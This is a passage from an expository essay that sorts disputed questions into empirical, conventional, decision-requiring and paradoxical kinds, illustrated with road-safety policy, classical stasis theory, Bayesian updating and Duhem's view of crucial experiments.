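# How to classify disputed questions as empirical, conventional, decision-requiring or paradoxical

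## The four kinds of disputed question

Disputed questions can be classified by what it would take to settle them. Evidence settles empirical questions. Conventional questions already have an answer that anybody can look up, because a law, a definition or a habit of speech supplies one. Decision-requiring questions have no answer until somebody chooses one. A few questions are paradoxical, meaning that they seem to have no acceptable answer. The classification applies to arguments in science, law, politics and ordinary life, and it helps people work out how to answer a question and who should answer it.

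Most real arguments mix the kinds. A resident who asks a council "Is this road too dangerous?" is asking a *mixed question*, one with parts of different kinds. These parts are fairly easy to separate.

### One road, four questions

A question is *empirical* if, once the parties agree on what its words mean, possible observations would favour one answer over another. How many road crashes happen and how badly they hurt people are empirical questions. The observations may not exist yet, and existing ones may conflict. Ireland's Road Safety Authority, in *Rural Speed Limit sign*, puts the share of pedestrians who die when hit by a motor vehicle at three in ten at 50 km/h, five in ten at 60 and nine in ten at 80. According to the World Health Organization's *Road traffic injuries*, the risk of death for pedestrians hit by the front of a car rises 4.5 times between 50 and 65 km/h. The two sets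 of figures cannot both describe the same collisions, since 4.5 times three in ten is more than 100%. How deadly these collisions are is still an empirical question, because better collision records would show which figures to trust.

The words must be fixed first because even a count of the dead depends on a definition. Under the international definition given by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, a road death is a casualty who dies within thirty days from the consequences of a crash on a public road involving at least one moving vehicle, excluding suicides. A British minister told Parliament that the thirty-day limit came from the 1968 Vienna convention on road traffic (Hansard, 1995). A forty-day limit would have produced a slightly larger count, which would have been just as much a matter of evidence.

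By contrast, "What is the speed limit on this road?" is a *conventional question*. People have already adopted a rule or usage that fixes the answer, and they could have adopted a different one. For example, many small rural roads in Ireland have a speed limit sign with no number on it. From 2015 the sign meant that drivers should use their own judgement and never exceed 80 km/h. On 7 February 2025, wherever the default limit changed, the same sign came to mean 60 km/h, so the right answer changed even though the road was the same. The Road Safety Authority warns that a limit is the maximum legal speed and not necessarily a safe one, so a driver who knows the limit may still not know whether the road is dangerous.

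A *decision-requiring question* is one that facts and existing conventions leave open, so somebody has to choose the answer. One example is how many crashes to tolerate before rebuilding a junction. Under the Australian Government's *Black Spot Program guidelines* (2024), a junction normally qualifies for federal repair money on its crash record if it has had at least three casualty crashes in five years in a metropolitan area, or two elsewhere, and the benefits of the work are at least twice its cost. For a stretch of road of three kilometres or more, the threshold is 0.2 casualty crashes per kilometre per year in the cities and 0.13 outside them. The crash records don't determine whether the number for a city junction should be three rather than two or four. The government can also change the thresholds, and it lowered the qualifying rate outside the cities in July 2024, as the Western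 Australian Local Government Association explained in *Changes to the Australian Government Black Spot Program Guidelines*. The Minister may still approve a project that falls short of the figures, and the government encourages states to put at least 30 per cent of the money towards sites where a safety audit has found a risk, whether or not anybody has crashed there.

A *paradoxical question* is one where every answer conflicts with something the parties have strong reason to accept. An example is which single extra kilometre per hour makes a road dangerous. The World Health Organization estimates that every 1 per cent rise in mean speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4 per cent, so where traffic averages 60 km/h, one more kilometre per hour adds roughly 7 per cent to the risk. That increase is worth avoiding, but it hardly turns a safe road into a dangerous one, and the same seems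 true of each further kilometre per hour. Yet traffic on a country lane is not dangerous at 20 km/h and is dangerous at 120. Picking one step, say from 73 to 74, looks arbitrary, but denying that there is such a step seems to imply that the lane is as safe at 120 as at 20. This is a form of the sorites paradox, the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. A legal limit of 60 does not answer the question, because it fixes where the offence begins, and nobody supposes that the lane becomes dangerous at 61.

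### Looking up an answer and choosing one

Conventional and decision-requiring questions are easy to confuse because people make the answers to both. They differ in whether anyone has made the answer yet. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a good example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A club meets for several years and then stops. Some years later, a few of its members form a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club, or started another one exactly like it?

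If the old club had a rule about how members could reconvene it, that rule settles the question, which is then conventional. But suppose the club had no such rule, no legal fact bears on the matter, and the members themselves would not answer the question. Then, Parfit argues, the claim that this is the same club is neither true nor false. Once we know who met and under what rules, there is nothing left to find out. People can still decide to call it the same club, but they are then choosing between two descriptions of the same events.

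Parfit calls a question of this sort "empty". Decision-requiring questions include the empty ones that nobody has yet answered, but many others have larger consequences. Whatever the club's members decide to call it, the same people held the same meetings. But if a government sets its threshold at three crashes instead of two, it will leave some junctions as they are, and some people will get hurt at them.

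The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster (1991) drew a similar distinction in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*: "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." He reasoned that once people choose a framework and rules for getting from question to answer, the answer to every decidable question is already fixed, even if it takes centuries to work out. When no framework determines the answer, people are free to choose an answer and are responsible for their choice.

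This only partly matches the fourfold scheme. Von Foerster's decidable questions include Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, whose answer can't be looked up. He also counted the origin of the universe as undecidable because nobody was there to watch. But in the same passage he mentioned the remnants of the Big Bang that radio antennas pick up, which are the kind of observation that makes a question empirical.

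A decision can become a convention. *Ministers O'Brien and Canney launch Slower Speeds, Safer Roads campaign*, from Ireland's Department of Transport, describes how the rural speed limit changed. A review of speed limits came out in September 2023, the Road Traffic Act became law in April 2024 with provisions for new default limits, and the 60 km/h limit took effect in February 2025. Setting the limit required a decision, and once that decision took effect, drivers could look up the limit. But people can still ask what the limit should be. In 2022 it was 80 km/h, which was no argument for keeping it there. *Undeciding the Decidable*, a reply to von Foerster, makes the general point that taking responsibility for open questions is not enough, because the frameworks that have closed the others may have injustices built into them.

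### Questions and disputes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, the logicians Belnap and Steel treat a question as an abstract thing and the interrogative sentence as only notation for it. One sentence can therefore stand for several questions. People can also disagree about one sentence for several reasons, so it helps to distinguish a question from a dispute about it.

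The philosopher David Chalmers concludes in *Verbal Disputes* that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the parties and what they already agree about, as well as on the sentence they dispute. A *verbal dispute* is one that arises wholly from disagreement about what a word means. Chalmers uses an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so as to keep the trunk between them. If two people agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel but still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, their dispute is verbal, because they disagree only about what "go round" means. But if they agree that the man went round some animal, and one of them thinks it was a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence is not verbal.

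Residents may disagree about whether a road is too dangerous for different reasons. One pair may disagree because one has heard of five crashes and the other of one. Another pair have read the same police file, but one calls a road dangerous if it has more crashes than average, and the other if he would not let a child walk along it alone. A third pair agree about the file and about what "dangerous" means, but disagree about whether preventing one injury every few years is worth closing a useful short cut. Reading the police file might settle the first disagreement, but not the other two. Anyone classifying a disputed question therefore has to find out first what the people arguing over it mean and what they already accept.

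### Presuppositions and cruxes

A question can also be faulty because it presupposes something false. Belnap and Steel say that a question *presupposes* a statement if and only if the question logically cannot have a true answer unless the statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the USA had exactly one president that year. Logicians call the denial of a presupposition a corrective answer, and most of them do not count it as a direct answer. Parfit gives a corrective answer to the question about the club. The question seems to offer two possibilities, one of which must be true, and he denies that there are two.

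Some questions look unanswerable only because they have a false presupposition. "Which of the road's two bridges is the weaker?" has no true direct answer if the road has one bridge, and pointing this out resolves the question without implying anything implausible. The question about the single dangerous kilometre per hour presupposes that there is exactly one. Someone can reply that there is none, but that leads back to the implausible conclusion that the lane is as safe at 120 as at 20. The definition of a paradoxical question therefore has to cover corrective answers, which reject a presupposition, as well as direct ones. Otherwise the question about the bridges would count as a paradox.

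Unlike a presupposition, which belongs to a question, a *crux* belongs to a person. If that person changed their mind about the crux, they would also change their mind about the whole question. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a technique called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for one point that is a crux for both of them and then try to check it. In its introduction to the technique, CFAR called the core concept fairly settled and the execution still in flux.

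Suppose a resident wants a roundabout because she believes crashes at the junction have injured four people since 2021, and she would drop the demand if the crash file showed no injuries. The number of injuries is a crux for her. A councillor would oppose the roundabout whether there were four injuries or ten, because he thinks the same money would save more people at a junction across town. The crash file could change only the resident's view. To change the councillor's, somebody would have to show him what the money would achieve at the other junction. That is also an empirical question, but a crux need not be empirical. If he believed instead that the town should spend nothing more on roads until it had repaired its schools, his crux would be a question of priorities, and crash files from either junction would not change his view.

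### What the sorting is for

People classify questions to decide how to answer them and who should do it. A University of Hong Kong module on strategic reasoning sorts them into three kinds. Empirical questions call for observations, experiments or expert help; conceptual questions call for reasoning about the meaning of words; and evaluative questions call for a value judgement, usually informed by facts. According to the module, many lasting controversies arise from a failure to see which kind of question is at issue. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *What Is a Philosophical Question?*, likewise distinguishes questions by the kind of informational resources needed to answer them.

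The fourfold scheme has no known single author. The Hong Kong module comes close to it but has no separate category for paradoxes, and its evaluative questions are not quite the same as decision-requiring ones. The members of Parfit's club, for example, have a choice to make even though hardly any value depends on it. Parfit and von Foerster each draw a version of the distinction between what a rule has settled and what remains to be chosen, but neither sets out all four kinds.

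In the Australian program, the division of labour follows the kinds of question fairly closely. State road agencies supply the expert assessment, a panel with members from the road agency, local government, and community and road user groups considers the nominations, and the Minister decides. An engineer knows more than a voter about how many injuries a new roundabout would prevent, but she has no special authority on how many injuries a town should accept. A council that leaves that to her is asking her to make a choice as well as a calculation. Anyone can answer the question about the speed limit by checking the current rule. No office can supply the answer to the question about the single kilometre per hour, so the useful work is to find out which of the conflicting claims to give up. The order of the work also matters for a mixed question, since nobody can count the dangerous roads in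 a county before settling what "dangerous" means.

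## Earlier schemes for sorting disputes

Teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece sorted disputes by what the two sides disagreed about. Buddhist monks sorted questions by how to answer them, and philosophers and debating coaches later drew up their own schemes. None of these schemes has exactly the four kinds of question described above, mostly because people designed them for different purposes.

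### Stasis theory and the killing of Clodius

Rhetoricians used the Greek word *stasis*, meaning a standing still, for the point in an argument where one side refuses to go along with the other. Hermagoras of Temnos drew up the first formal system of such points in the second century BC. His book has not survived, but scholars have reconstructed the system from later quotations. According to Nadeau's *Classical Systems of Stases in Greek* (1959), Hermagoras asked four questions about any problem: whether it exists, what it essentially is, how serious the circumstances make it, and whether this particular body should act on it. Rhetoricians call disagreements on these points conjecture, definition, quality and objection.

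Cicero's *De Inventione* explains four questions for sorting disputes. In a murder trial, they are whether the accused killed anybody, what to call the killing, whether it was justified, and whether this is the right court. Decades later, in 52 BC, Cicero defended the Roman politician Milo, who was on trial for the death of his rival Clodius. Clodius had died in a fight between the two men's parties on a road outside Rome.

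If Milo had denied any part in the death, the dispute would have been one of conjecture. Cicero allows questions of fact about the past, present and future, such as whether Ulysses killed Ajax and whether Rome would suffer for leaving Carthage unharmed. These are all empirical questions. A dispute is one of definition when the parties agree about what happened but not about what to call it. Milo's side could have accepted every detail of the fight and still denied that a man is a murderer when his slaves kill somebody without his orders. An objection would have been a claim, for example, that the wrong person was prosecuting him or that the case belonged in another court.

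Cicero defended Milo mainly on quality. In *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation), the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian reports that Cicero called the killing justified because Clodius had tried to ambush Milo, and added that Milo had not planned to kill him. Brutus, who wrote a defence of Milo only as an exercise, also exulted that Milo had killed a bad citizen. The same killing could therefore raise different disputes, depending on the defence. Elsewhere in the work, Quintilian notes that some rhetoricians classed whether Milo was justified as a matter of quality, but classed the point the judge has to decide, whether Clodius lay in wait, as a matter of conjecture. The ambush was a crux for a juror who accepted only Cicero's argument, but Brutus's extra argument did not depend on it.

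Quintilian believed that the two parties had met by chance, but in the *Institutio Oratoria* he admired the way Cicero shifted the blame for the ambush to Clodius. He also saw that an answer on one point can weaken an answer on another. He thought it safer to say that the slaves acted without Milo's knowledge, but this made it harder to argue that Clodius deserved to die. Cicero therefore added that any man would have wanted his slaves to act as Milo's did.

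Heath, in *The substructure of stasis-theory from Hermagoras to Hermogenes*, describes the theory's aim as classifying problems by the underlying structure of the dispute. A speaker who sees that structure can choose which point to contest. Charney (2022), in *Stasis*, a modern account of the system, retells Leonard Swett's description of Abraham Lincoln as a trial lawyer, whom Swett had faced in court. Lincoln would amiably concede one point after another, and his opponent would realise too late that Lincoln had given up six points he could not win in order to win the seventh.

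*On Stasis*, by the second-century AD Greek rhetorician Hermogenes, arranges the stases as a series of tests. The speaker first asks whether it is clear what happened. If it isn't, the issue is conjecture. If it is clear, but the act seems to lack something its description requires, the issue is definition. If nothing is missing, the issue is quality, which covers both past acts and future ones, such as whether the Athenians should bury the Persian dead at Marathon. Objection is separate, because it concerns whether the case should come to trial at all.

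Putting future acts under quality makes a decision look like a single question of right or advantage. Hermagoras had done much the same, and Cicero thought it a serious mistake. He argued that deliberation cannot be one of the issues, because a single deliberation can contain a disputed fact, a disputed name, a disputed judgement and a procedural objection. In this report's terms, Cicero had noticed that questions about what to do are usually mixed.

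### When the law does not settle the case

Stasis theory does not cleanly separate conventional questions from decision-requiring ones. Hermogenes imagines a man who steals private property from a temple. Temple robbery carries the death penalty, while a thief only has to repay twice the value. The man admits taking the property but says he is a thief, not a temple robber. If the law defines temple robbery as the theft of sacred objects, the court can look up the answer. If the law has no definition and no earlier usage settles the matter, the court has to choose one. Hermogenes classifies both as disputes over definition.

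The rhetoricians came closer to the distinction in a separate list of legal questions, which covers several ways a written law can fail to settle a case. One traditional example in Nadeau is a law that condemns any foreigner who climbs the city walls. A foreigner climbs them to defend the city. The prosecutor relies on the wording of the law and the defender on its purpose. In another example, one law bars a disinherited son from receiving any of his father's goods, and another makes whoever stays aboard an abandoned ship its owner. A disinherited son stays aboard his father's abandoned ship.

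Both laws apply to the son and the court cannot follow both, which makes the case look a little like a paradox. But lawmakers made the two laws and can rank them, and until they do, a judge can end the dispute by choosing one. Speakers had no reason to present the case as a choice, so each side argued that the law, properly understood, already favoured its client. In the twentieth century, the philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Rudolf Carnap distinguished much more explicitly between finding an answer and choosing one.

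Some versions also covered disputes about words. Posidonius, a Stoic philosopher who taught Cicero, divided stases into those about things and those about words. According to Nadeau, he asked of any word whether it has a meaning, what it means, how many meanings it has and how it came to have them. These questions would help with a verbal dispute, but they would not settle which meaning a court should adopt when a law allows several.

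### Questions to leave alone

Hermagoras also listed questions on which no proper dispute can arise. A case may have too little evidence, evidence too evenly balanced for either side to prevail, or nearly all its evidence on one side. It may also be *aporon*, meaning that a conclusion is difficult or impossible to reach. The traditional example is a dream in which Alexander the Great was urged not to trust dreams.

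If Alexander trusts the dream, he has to distrust it along with every other dream. If he distrusts it, he loses the reason it gave him for distrusting dreams. This is circular, like a paradox, but he can escape by ignoring the dream and making up his mind about dreams on other grounds. Someone puzzled by which single kilometre per hour makes a lane dangerous can't escape so easily. The category of *aporon* is also wider than paradox. *Canons of Rhetoric*, a course page on these questions, includes the child who asks "why?" after every answer. The difficulty there is that the justification never ends, rather than that all the answers are unacceptable.

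Hermogenes added to the list. In one addition, as Nadeau reports it, a man demands that another repay a loan with interest, while the other insists that the money was a deposit for safekeeping. A new law then cancels all debts. The first man now asks for the return of his deposit, and the second says that it was a debt. Each must now argue for the account he had denied, but witnesses or a written agreement could still settle whether the money was a loan.

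The rhetoricians grouped these cases together because, for whatever reason, none of them made a good contest. Hermogenes required each side to have different, persuasive arguments, and the verdict to be reachable but not obvious or prejudged. A skilled advocate might still rescue a case that seemed prejudged. Cicero, for example, answered the earlier verdicts against Milo before giving his own account of the fight. A paradox offered no similar opening, so the rhetoricians could classify it but had no method for working on it.

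In AN 4:42, a short discourse in the early Buddhist scriptures, the Buddha sorts questions by the reply they need. Some need a straightforward answer, some need an analytical one, which the translator explains as defining or redefining the terms, and some need a question in return. The rest should be put aside. If a resident asks whether a road is too dangerous, an engineer might reasonably ask "For whom?" in return, because she cannot give a useful answer until she knows whether the resident means drivers or children on foot.

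*The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue between a king and the monk Nāgasena, applies the list to a difficult case. The monk Māluṅkyaputta asked the Buddha questions such as whether the world is eternal, and the Buddha did not reply. The king argues that the Buddha must have either not known the answers or wanted to hide something. A Buddhist can accept neither explanation, so the king's question is paradoxical as he puts it. Nāgasena rejects the presupposition that these are the only two explanations. He says that there are four kinds of problem and that the Buddha stayed silent for neither reason.

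However, a question need not be paradoxical to be put aside. The verse that ends AN 4:42 praises the monk who "rejects the worthless, grasps the worthwhile", which suggests that a teacher may put a question aside because the answer would not help the pupil. The question of whether the world is eternal, for example, may well have an answer. Putting a question aside is a way of handling it, and a teacher could do this with an empirical question, a trivial choice or a real paradox.

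### Facts, values and labels

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume divided the objects of inquiry into relations of ideas, which thought alone can establish, and matters of fact, which depend on experience. Relations of ideas include arithmetical truths, such as that three times five is half of thirty. Tomorrow's sunrise is a matter of fact, because the sun could fail to rise without contradiction. In a passage that Floridi quotes, Hume tells the reader to burn any book that contains neither reasoning about number nor experimental reasoning about fact.

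Hume's matters of fact correspond well to empirical questions, but his division splits conventional questions between matters of fact and relations of ideas. The speed limit that the Irish authorities have set for a rural road is a matter of fact about what some people did. But it follows from the meaning of the words and the numbers that a driver doing 70 is breaking a limit of 60. Neither category determines how many crashes a government should tolerate at a junction. Hume attributed moral judgement largely to sentiment, so he did not expect observation or calculation alone to settle such a choice.

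Debating coaches often divide motions into fact, value and policy. "Speed cameras prevent deaths" is a motion of fact, "Safety matters more than convenience" is one of value, and "The council should install speed cameras" is one of policy. Debaters can tell from the type of motion what they have to prove. A policy motion is a mixed question because it usually requires them to argue about facts and values as well. The council may also have no choice to make if a law already requires the cameras.

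Charney uses a finer division for modern public argument, with five stases: existence, definition, cause, value and action. She imagines accusing a neighbour of stealing her bicycle. She has to show that she owned a bicycle and the neighbour now has it, that this was theft, not a loan, and that the neighbour had the means and motive to take it. She might add that the battered old bicycle is a cherished heirloom, then ask for its return and the neighbour's punishment. With only three categories, the dispute over whether the neighbour stole or borrowed the bicycle could easily be mistaken for one of fact, even if both women agreed on everything that was said and done.

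An informal scheme that circulates online avoids this by adding a category for labels to those for facts, values and strategy. Strategy covers disagreements about how to reach a shared goal, and most of these turn out to be empirical. For example, two people who both want to reduce animal suffering may disagree about whether changing their own diet would do much. If they argue instead about whether a plant-based meal from a hamburger chain counts as "vegan", the dispute is about a label, and the usual advice is to drop it or find the real disagreement underneath. That advice suits the meal but would not have helped Hermogenes's thief, because the legal penalty was death under one label and repayment under the other. Koçak and colleagues divide disagreements further, into five types of premise, for arguments about AI risk.

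### What remains after the facts are in

Floridi gets his principle from computer science, where researchers classify problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. He classifies questions by the information needed to answer them. In his example of a party, Alice needs empirical information to learn who is coming on Saturday. To work out whether there will be enough chairs if the guests bring their spouses, she also needs arithmetic. But she and Bob could know everything about the guests and the chairs and still reasonably disagree about whether to have a party at all. Floridi calls such a question *open*.

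His test is whether it makes sense to ask the question again. Once Bob has said that eight people are coming, Alice ordinarily has no reason to ask again. But she could hear every fact about Saturday and still reasonably reply, "Yes, but why are we having a party?" The test separates open questions from those that people cannot answer yet. Perhaps nobody knows whether there will be a financial crisis next year, but the question is closed because observations will settle it by the end of that year.

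Some philosophers have denied that any open questions exist. Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, expected philosophical problems to turn out to be either misunderstandings of language or really scientific questions. Floridi answers that most of the important questions in people's lives are open, such as whether Bob should propose to Alice or whether they should have children. He adds that whether open questions exist is itself an open question. The everyday examples are more persuasive, because Schlick could call this last question another misunderstanding of language.

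Floridi also accepts that his definition lets in trivial questions, such as whether to wear brown or black shoes to the party. A more serious difficulty for sorting disputes is that the definition groups choices with paradoxes. Informed people can go on disagreeing about whether a lane becomes dangerous at one exact speed, just as they can about the party. Alice and Bob can end their disagreement by sending out invitations, but announcing a number would not make the claims about the lane consistent.

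### The schemes compared

The table shows where each of the four kinds of question falls in the earlier schemes.

| Scheme | Empirical | Conventional | Decision-requiring | Paradoxical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stasis theory | Conjecture | Mostly definition and objection | Definition and quality; the legal questions cover some gaps in existing rules | Sometimes *aporon*, among questions unfit for debate |
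| Four ways of answering | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category | Possibly among questions to put aside |
| Relations of ideas and matters of fact | Matters of fact | Split between the two | No category | No category |
| Fact, value and policy | Fact | Usually fact | Value and policy, often with facts included | No category |
| Facts, values, strategy and labels | Facts and most of strategy | Facts or labels | Values, some strategy and some labels | No category |
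| Empirical, logico-mathematical and open | Empirical | Mostly empirical | Open | Open |

The four kinds also handle mathematics less well than Hume's and Floridi's schemes, which both have a place for it. Goldbach's conjecture fits badly into the four kinds. It could be called conventional, because mathematicians adopted the axioms and could have adopted others, but its answer can't be looked up the way a speed limit can.

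The schemes' purposes explain how they order questions as well as how they categorize them. The University of Hong Kong module treats conceptual questions as the most basic, because nobody can find out whether light escapes from a black hole without knowing what a black hole is. Hermogenes began with what happened, which suits a court, where both sides can point to a particular corpse at the start and may need to name the crime only later. The Buddhist scheme needs no fixed order, because a teacher deals with one pupil and one question at a time.

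Courts and legislatures also have to act, which philosophers seldom have to do. Charney describes George Pullman's analysis of the US Senate hearings on Clarence Thomas, a nominee to the Supreme Court. Pullman argues that the debate stalled over whether the alleged sexual harassment had happened, because the witnesses were equally credible and no further evidence was available. He also argues that the senators never properly considered other questions about Thomas's fitness. Hermagoras would have called the question unfit for debate because the evidence was balanced, but the senators still had to vote, and they confirmed Thomas.

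## Questions that evidence can settle

The hearings on Clarence Thomas stalled over what had been said in several disputed conversations. That question was empirical, even though nobody could answer it. A recording would have supported one account over the other, and both sides could have agreed on that before anyone looked for one. This suggests testing whether a question is empirical by asking if the parties can name, in advance, an observation that would count for one answer and against the other.

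People in a dispute have to name in advance the evidence that would settle it, because they can fit almost any observation to a view they already hold. The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler who saw confirmation of their theories everywhere. When someone rejected a theory, these admirers blamed that person's class interest or untreated repressions, so even disbelief seemed to support it.

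Popper's standard was stricter than this test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that scientific theories entail predictions that future observations might show to be false. But an observation can count against an answer without refuting it. If a forecaster gives rain a 20 per cent chance, one wet day does not refute her forecast, but people have good reason to stop trusting her if it rains on half the days she gives that figure.

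### A fact, a forecast and a cause

A resident might say that crashes at a junction have injured four people, while a councillor says one. Both can agree that finding four injured people named in the police file would support the resident. Answering a question about a present or past fact requires finding the records or taking a measurement, then checking that nothing is missing. Police files often leave out minor crashes, for example, so hospital records may help.

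If the question is whether the junction will have fewer injuries next year than this year, the parties can say what observation would settle it but cannot make it yet. They need to write down the date, the source of the figures and the rule for counting. Otherwise the loser can dispute afterwards whether a cyclist who fell ten metres from the junction counts. Until the year ends, they have only indirect evidence, such as what happened at similar junctions.

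It is harder to find out whether a new roundabout *caused* a fall in injuries. The Australian program described earlier mostly picks junctions with several recent crashes. Some of these junctions have just had bad luck and would probably have fewer crashes later without any building work. A fall in injuries is therefore evidence that the roundabout helped only if it is larger than the fall at similar junctions that nobody rebuilt.

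An experimenter can sometimes produce the cause himself. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem describes a physiologist who believes that the anterior roots of the spinal nerves control movement and the posterior roots carry sensation. The physiologist predicts that if he cuts a particular anterior root, part of the body will stop moving but keep its feeling. After the cut, he has to report every quiver that contradicts his prediction. He may not attribute a quiver to some other cause unless a separate experiment has given evidence of it.

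### How evidence brings people together

Two people who disagree strongly at first can still end up agreeing. Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret nuclear weapons programme, and another thinks there is a 90 per cent chance. Inspectors then find radioactive residue at a site, and both analysts think the residue is ten times more likely if the programme exists than if it does not.

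Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is easiest to apply to odds. Each analyst multiplies his starting odds by ten. The sceptic's 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, which become 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent. The believer's odds go from 9 to 1 up to 90 to 1, or about 99 per cent. If the inspectors find residue at a second site, the sceptic moves to 100 to 9, about 92 per cent, and the believer to 900 to 1, about 99.9 per cent. The gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 46 after the first find and to 8 after the second.

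The believer's odds are still 81 times the sceptic's, but the two analysts agree in practice because both are now close to certain. This works only if the second finding is fresh evidence. If one faulty detector produced both readings, the second should move them much less. It also fails for anyone who starts at odds of exactly zero, since zero multiplied by ten is still zero. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) quotes a strong version of the idea from the statistician Leonard Savage. He held that someone who follows Bayes's rule and does not rule out the truth at the start will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative.

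### When the same evidence keeps people apart

The analysts converged because they agreed about how likely the residue was under each hypothesis. If the sceptic had thought the local rock would give the same reading with or without a programme, the finding would have given him no reason to change his mind. He might also have thought that a government with a real programme would have scrubbed its sites, so that any residue more probably came from hospitals or mines. If he considered the finding ten times more likely without a programme, each new site with residue would make him more doubtful that one existed.

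| Sites with residue | Believer | Sceptic who agrees what residue means | Sceptic who blames the rock | Sceptic who expects a clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 52.6% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 91.7% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.1% | 10% | 0.01% |

All four follow Bayes's rule correctly. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a case much like that of the sceptic who blames the rock. One person learns the answer from a long run of results, but the other considers the same results uninformative and keeps his original belief.

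Acemoglu and his co-authors describe two economists who read an estimate showing that people's behaviour depends on that of their peers. The one who already believed that such effects are small is more likely to blame the data or the method, which need not be stubbornness. In their nuclear residue example, finding residue at three sites would look like conclusive evidence, but finding it everywhere in the country would make a sensible person suspect the measurements.

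They also prove that tiny doubts about what the evidence means can prevent agreement. In any model where two people are sure how likely each signal is under each hypothesis, adding a vanishingly small amount of the right kind of uncertainty about those likelihoods leaves both people nearly certain that their beliefs will differ significantly in the end. Not every small doubt has this effect. In their main example, agreement still holds if the probability a person gives to surprising signal frequencies declines quickly, as in a normal distribution, but not if it declines slowly. The theorem also describes beliefs after an endless supply of evidence, and most real disputes end long before that. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the two people's beliefs can stay very close for long periods before they diverge.

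People can often investigate a disagreement about what evidence means, just as they can the original question. The analysts could take the detector to a region with the same rock and no suspected programme. If it gave the same readings there, the believer would have to reconsider. Naming the observation in advance also helps, because each analyst has to say what residue would mean before he knows whether there is any. They need not agree on exactly how much more likely residue is with a programme than without one. If the sceptic thought it only twice as likely, finding residue at two sites would raise his probability of a programme to just 31 per cent, but finding it at ten would raise it to 99 per cent.

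### Foucault's experiment on light

Even when both sides name the observation in advance, the result may not show which assumption was wrong. Duhem's best-known example is the dispute over what light is. Newton, and later Laplace and Biot, thought light consisted of tiny projectiles. In their theory, water attracts the projectiles as they enter it, which explains why the ray bends and implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Huygens, Young and Fresnel thought light was a wave, and their theory implied that it travels more slowly in water.

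The physicist François Arago proposed a way to compare the speeds of light in air and water, but it was not workable. Léon Foucault modified it and carried out the experiment in 1850. He used a rotating mirror to form two spots of light, one colourless and the other greenish from its passage through water. The greenish spot would appear to the left of the colourless one if light travelled faster in water, and to the right if it travelled more slowly. It appeared to the right. Wilholt (2012) explains in *Conventionalism* that Foucault and many other scientists of the time took this as the final blow to the projectile theory.

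Duhem disagreed for two reasons. First, the predicted speed of light in water depended both on the claim that light consists of projectiles and on assumptions about how water acts on them. Foucault's result showed that at least one of these claims was false, but not which one. Duhem thought physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with the experiment if they had cared to. Second, he denied that refuting one theory could prove the other, because there might be a third. Arago had assumed that light must be either a body or a wave in a medium, but Maxwell later showed that it could equally be an electrical disturbance.

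The same problem arises outside physics. If injuries at a junction do not fall after the council builds a roundabout, the roundabout may be useless, or traffic may have grown, or the police may have started recording minor crashes. Similarly, if an AI system fails a test, the test may be flawed. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the patient's whole condition, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and examine each one. The council is more like the watchmaker, because it can check the traffic counts and the police's recording rules separately. Duhem limited his claim to physics, where interpreting an observation always involves other parts of physical theory. Wilholt notes that later philosophers extended it much further.

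Duhem thought that such disputes eventually end. Biot defended the projectile theory for years by adding one correction after another, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. He could have held out longer without making a logical error, but Duhem thought that doing so would have shown a lack of "good sense". Good sense is vague, and people reach the same judgement at different times, so the dispute between an old theory and a new one can be long.

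The philosopher Alejandro Cassini (2015) argues that Duhem was too critical of crucial experiments. In his view, both sides can describe the result of such an experiment in neutral terms, and the result can confirm one theory and count against its rival without giving sufficient reason to accept or reject either. This seems right, and it fits the two analysts' arithmetic. A lower speed of light in water was much more likely under the wave theory than under Biot's version of the projectile theory, so the result should have made an undecided physicist much more confident in the wave theory. It gave less reason to rule out every possible particle theory, and in the twentieth century physicists did return to particles of light, in a very different form.

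It is sometimes right to change an assumption to save a theory. When Uranus did not move as astronomers expected, they kept Newton's law of gravitation and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They worked out where that planet must be and found Neptune there. Popper allowed such changes, provided that scientists aimed at new predictions that observations could show to be false.

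But extra assumptions can also make a question that evidence can't settle seem to pass the test. Suppose somebody blames the crashes at the junction on a ghost. No crash record bears on that claim until she adds that the ghost comes out only on Fridays, and then the dates of the crashes seem relevant. Lutz (2010), in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability*, similarly argues that a criterion proposed by the philosopher Elliott Sober counts almost any theory as empirical because it restricts such additions too weakly. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand on both the observation and the assumptions that connect it to each answer.

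### Eight billion mice

Sometimes the parties know which observation would settle their dispute, but nobody has the resources to make it. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), proposed the word *trans-scientific* for questions of fact that people can state in scientific language but science cannot answer.

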